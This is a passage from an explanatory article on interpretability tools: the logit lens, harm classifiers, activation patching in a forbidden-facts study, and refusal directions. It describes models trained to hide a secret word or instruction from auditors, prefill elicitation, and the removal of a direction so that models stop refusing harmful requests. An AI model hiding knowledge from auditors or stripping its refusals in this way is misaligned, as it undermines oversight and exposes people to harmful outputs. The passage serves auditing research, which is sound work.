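| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The lens found words that the models withheld, but guessing the words from hints in the models' output worked better. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this would work as well on a model that hides a goal instead of a word.

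In a later, larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from one exchange. For the hidden word, the auditor also received the lens's top 100 tokens.

With ordinary prompts, the lens generally helped the auditor. Tokens taken the same way from the original model, before it learned the secret, gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control makes it unlikely that the lens was just picking up words related to the conversation.

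Every method largely failed to reveal the hidden word when the model was told outright to give up the secret. A model can refuse without using the word, so its internal state at that point may contain no trace of the word. The model may therefore have learned a secret that the lens doesn't show.

For the other two secrets, the lens helped even with direct demands. Writing the start of an answer and letting the model finish it worked better, succeeding more than 90% of the time. On the hidden word, this approach usually produced a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers think training had suppressed the English token specifically, because the word was much easier to elicit in other languages. A breakdown that scored only " gold" could therefore make the secret look safer than it was.

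In one printed example, a model whose word was "gold" received the message "Clue me in" and replied with a hint about a metal and a colour. At layer 32, just before the reply, the lens's top token was "gold", and the next three were versions of "Sorry". The model did not refuse, so an apology ranked near the top at a middle layer is weak evidence of a coming refusal.

The training method can inflate such results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the model on the hidden word without mixing in ordinary chat data, which biased its internal state towards the secret and made the lens unrealistically effective. For the final version, they used at least ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret. The first study describes training on the game alone, so its 35% and 75% may be too high for the same reason.

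### Faults of the lens

The lens assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way as the last one. A model could instead rotate its internal state at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then show nonsense. *interpreting GPT* argues that models are unlikely to do this, because each layer only adds to the existing state and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. A later note on the post reports that a modified version of the lens made some models much easier to read, so the plain version can fail even when the information is there.

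A second weakness, which matters for leaks, is copied words. One test gave GPT-2 a sentence about people who "say plasma", followed by the start of a near repetition. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. A password that a model is about to copy from its prompt could be just as hard to see in the earlier layers. One remedy is to look at other positions. Where "plasma" first appeared in the text, it kept a very high rank in later layers, and nostalgebraist guesses that this is how the model stores rare words for copying.

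The lens also shows the state only as a prediction of the next token. A trained classifier can find other information in the state, but the model may not use that information. Howard and colleagues trained one to recognise ten categories of harm in Qwen2.5-7B's state at the last prompt token. Its average AUROC was 0.937 at block 22, but it was already 0.903 at block 0, the first block, when the model had done little processing. A classifier's ability to read a category at some block therefore doesn't show that the category determines the model's answer there.

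### Changing the model's internal state

To test whether an internal signal matters, researchers change it and check whether the odds of the output move as predicted. In *Forbidden Facts*, the state at the end of the prompt is a sum of 1,057 contributions, most of them from attention heads, components that bring in information from other tokens. Wang and colleagues copied one component's contribution from a run where the prompt forbade the correct answer into a run where it forbade a wrong one. They left the other contributions unchanged and measured how far the log-odds of the correct answer fell.

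They ranked the components by this effect and then transplanted them together, starting from the top. The first 35 suppressed the correct answer as strongly as all 1,057 did. In two larger versions of Llama-2, this took 36 and 34 components. The components' combined effect on the log-odds was larger than the sum of their separate effects, so they did not work independently.

The alternatives in the ordinary breakdown support this account. If the top four tokens are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" when the prompt forbids a wrong word, then forbidding "Football" instead reliably produces "Tennis". This is expected if the components push down the correct word and its close variants but leave the order of the other tokens unchanged. The ranking provides a prediction that the explanation has to match, but it doesn't explain the behaviour.

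Wang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse on the "from California" prompt. Restoring the top head's contribution from the normal run raised the probability of "California" from 17.7% to 37.3%, and restoring the top three heads' contributions raised it to 59.9%. Also restoring four components of another type brought it to 94.3%, close to the original 96.3%. This is strong evidence about what caused the wrong answer, but only for this prompt.

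Knowing which components matter doesn't show how they work. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. But one of the 35 heads gave it only 0.04%, and a head outside that group attended to the word more and suppressed it more than that one did. The researchers could not fully explain why even one head attends to the forbidden word. They describe the model's methods as messy heuristics, but acknowledge that stronger models may be tidier or that heads may be the wrong units to study.

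Researchers studying refusals have mostly intervened on directions in the model's internal state. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that made models refuse harmless requests when added and stopped them refusing harmful ones when removed. The steering test on LeakGauge applied the same idea to leaks.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) asked whether all refusals share that direction. For each of eleven categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person, they found a direction as in the LeakGauge test, by comparing prompts the model should decline with ordinary ones. The directions differed considerably. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes to −0.06 between incomplete requests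 and harmless requests that look harmful.

They then added or removed each direction and counted refusals on 200 prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unchanged model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. The ranges cover all eleven directions:

| Model and change | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, direction added | 98–100% | 88–100% |
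| Gemma 2 9B, direction removed | 0–45% | 0–2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction added | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction removed | 35–64% | 0–49% |

Adding almost any of the directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. One direction led the model to stress that it isn't human, another to express confusion, and others to cite the law or the risk of harm. Two interventions with the same effect on refusals could therefore look different in a breakdown, especially to someone who reads only the probability of "I".

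Using a direction to make a model refuse everything shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that it caused the refusal in a particular transcript. A closer test is to remove the direction while the model processes that same prompt and see whether the log-odds of the refusal fall. Even if they don't fall, the direction may have contributed to the original refusal. Removing a direction left Llama refusing 35% to 64% of the harmful prompts, not far from the original 50%. Hawasly and Boughorbel suggest that Llama has redundant routes to a refusal, so if one is blocked, another can still produce it.
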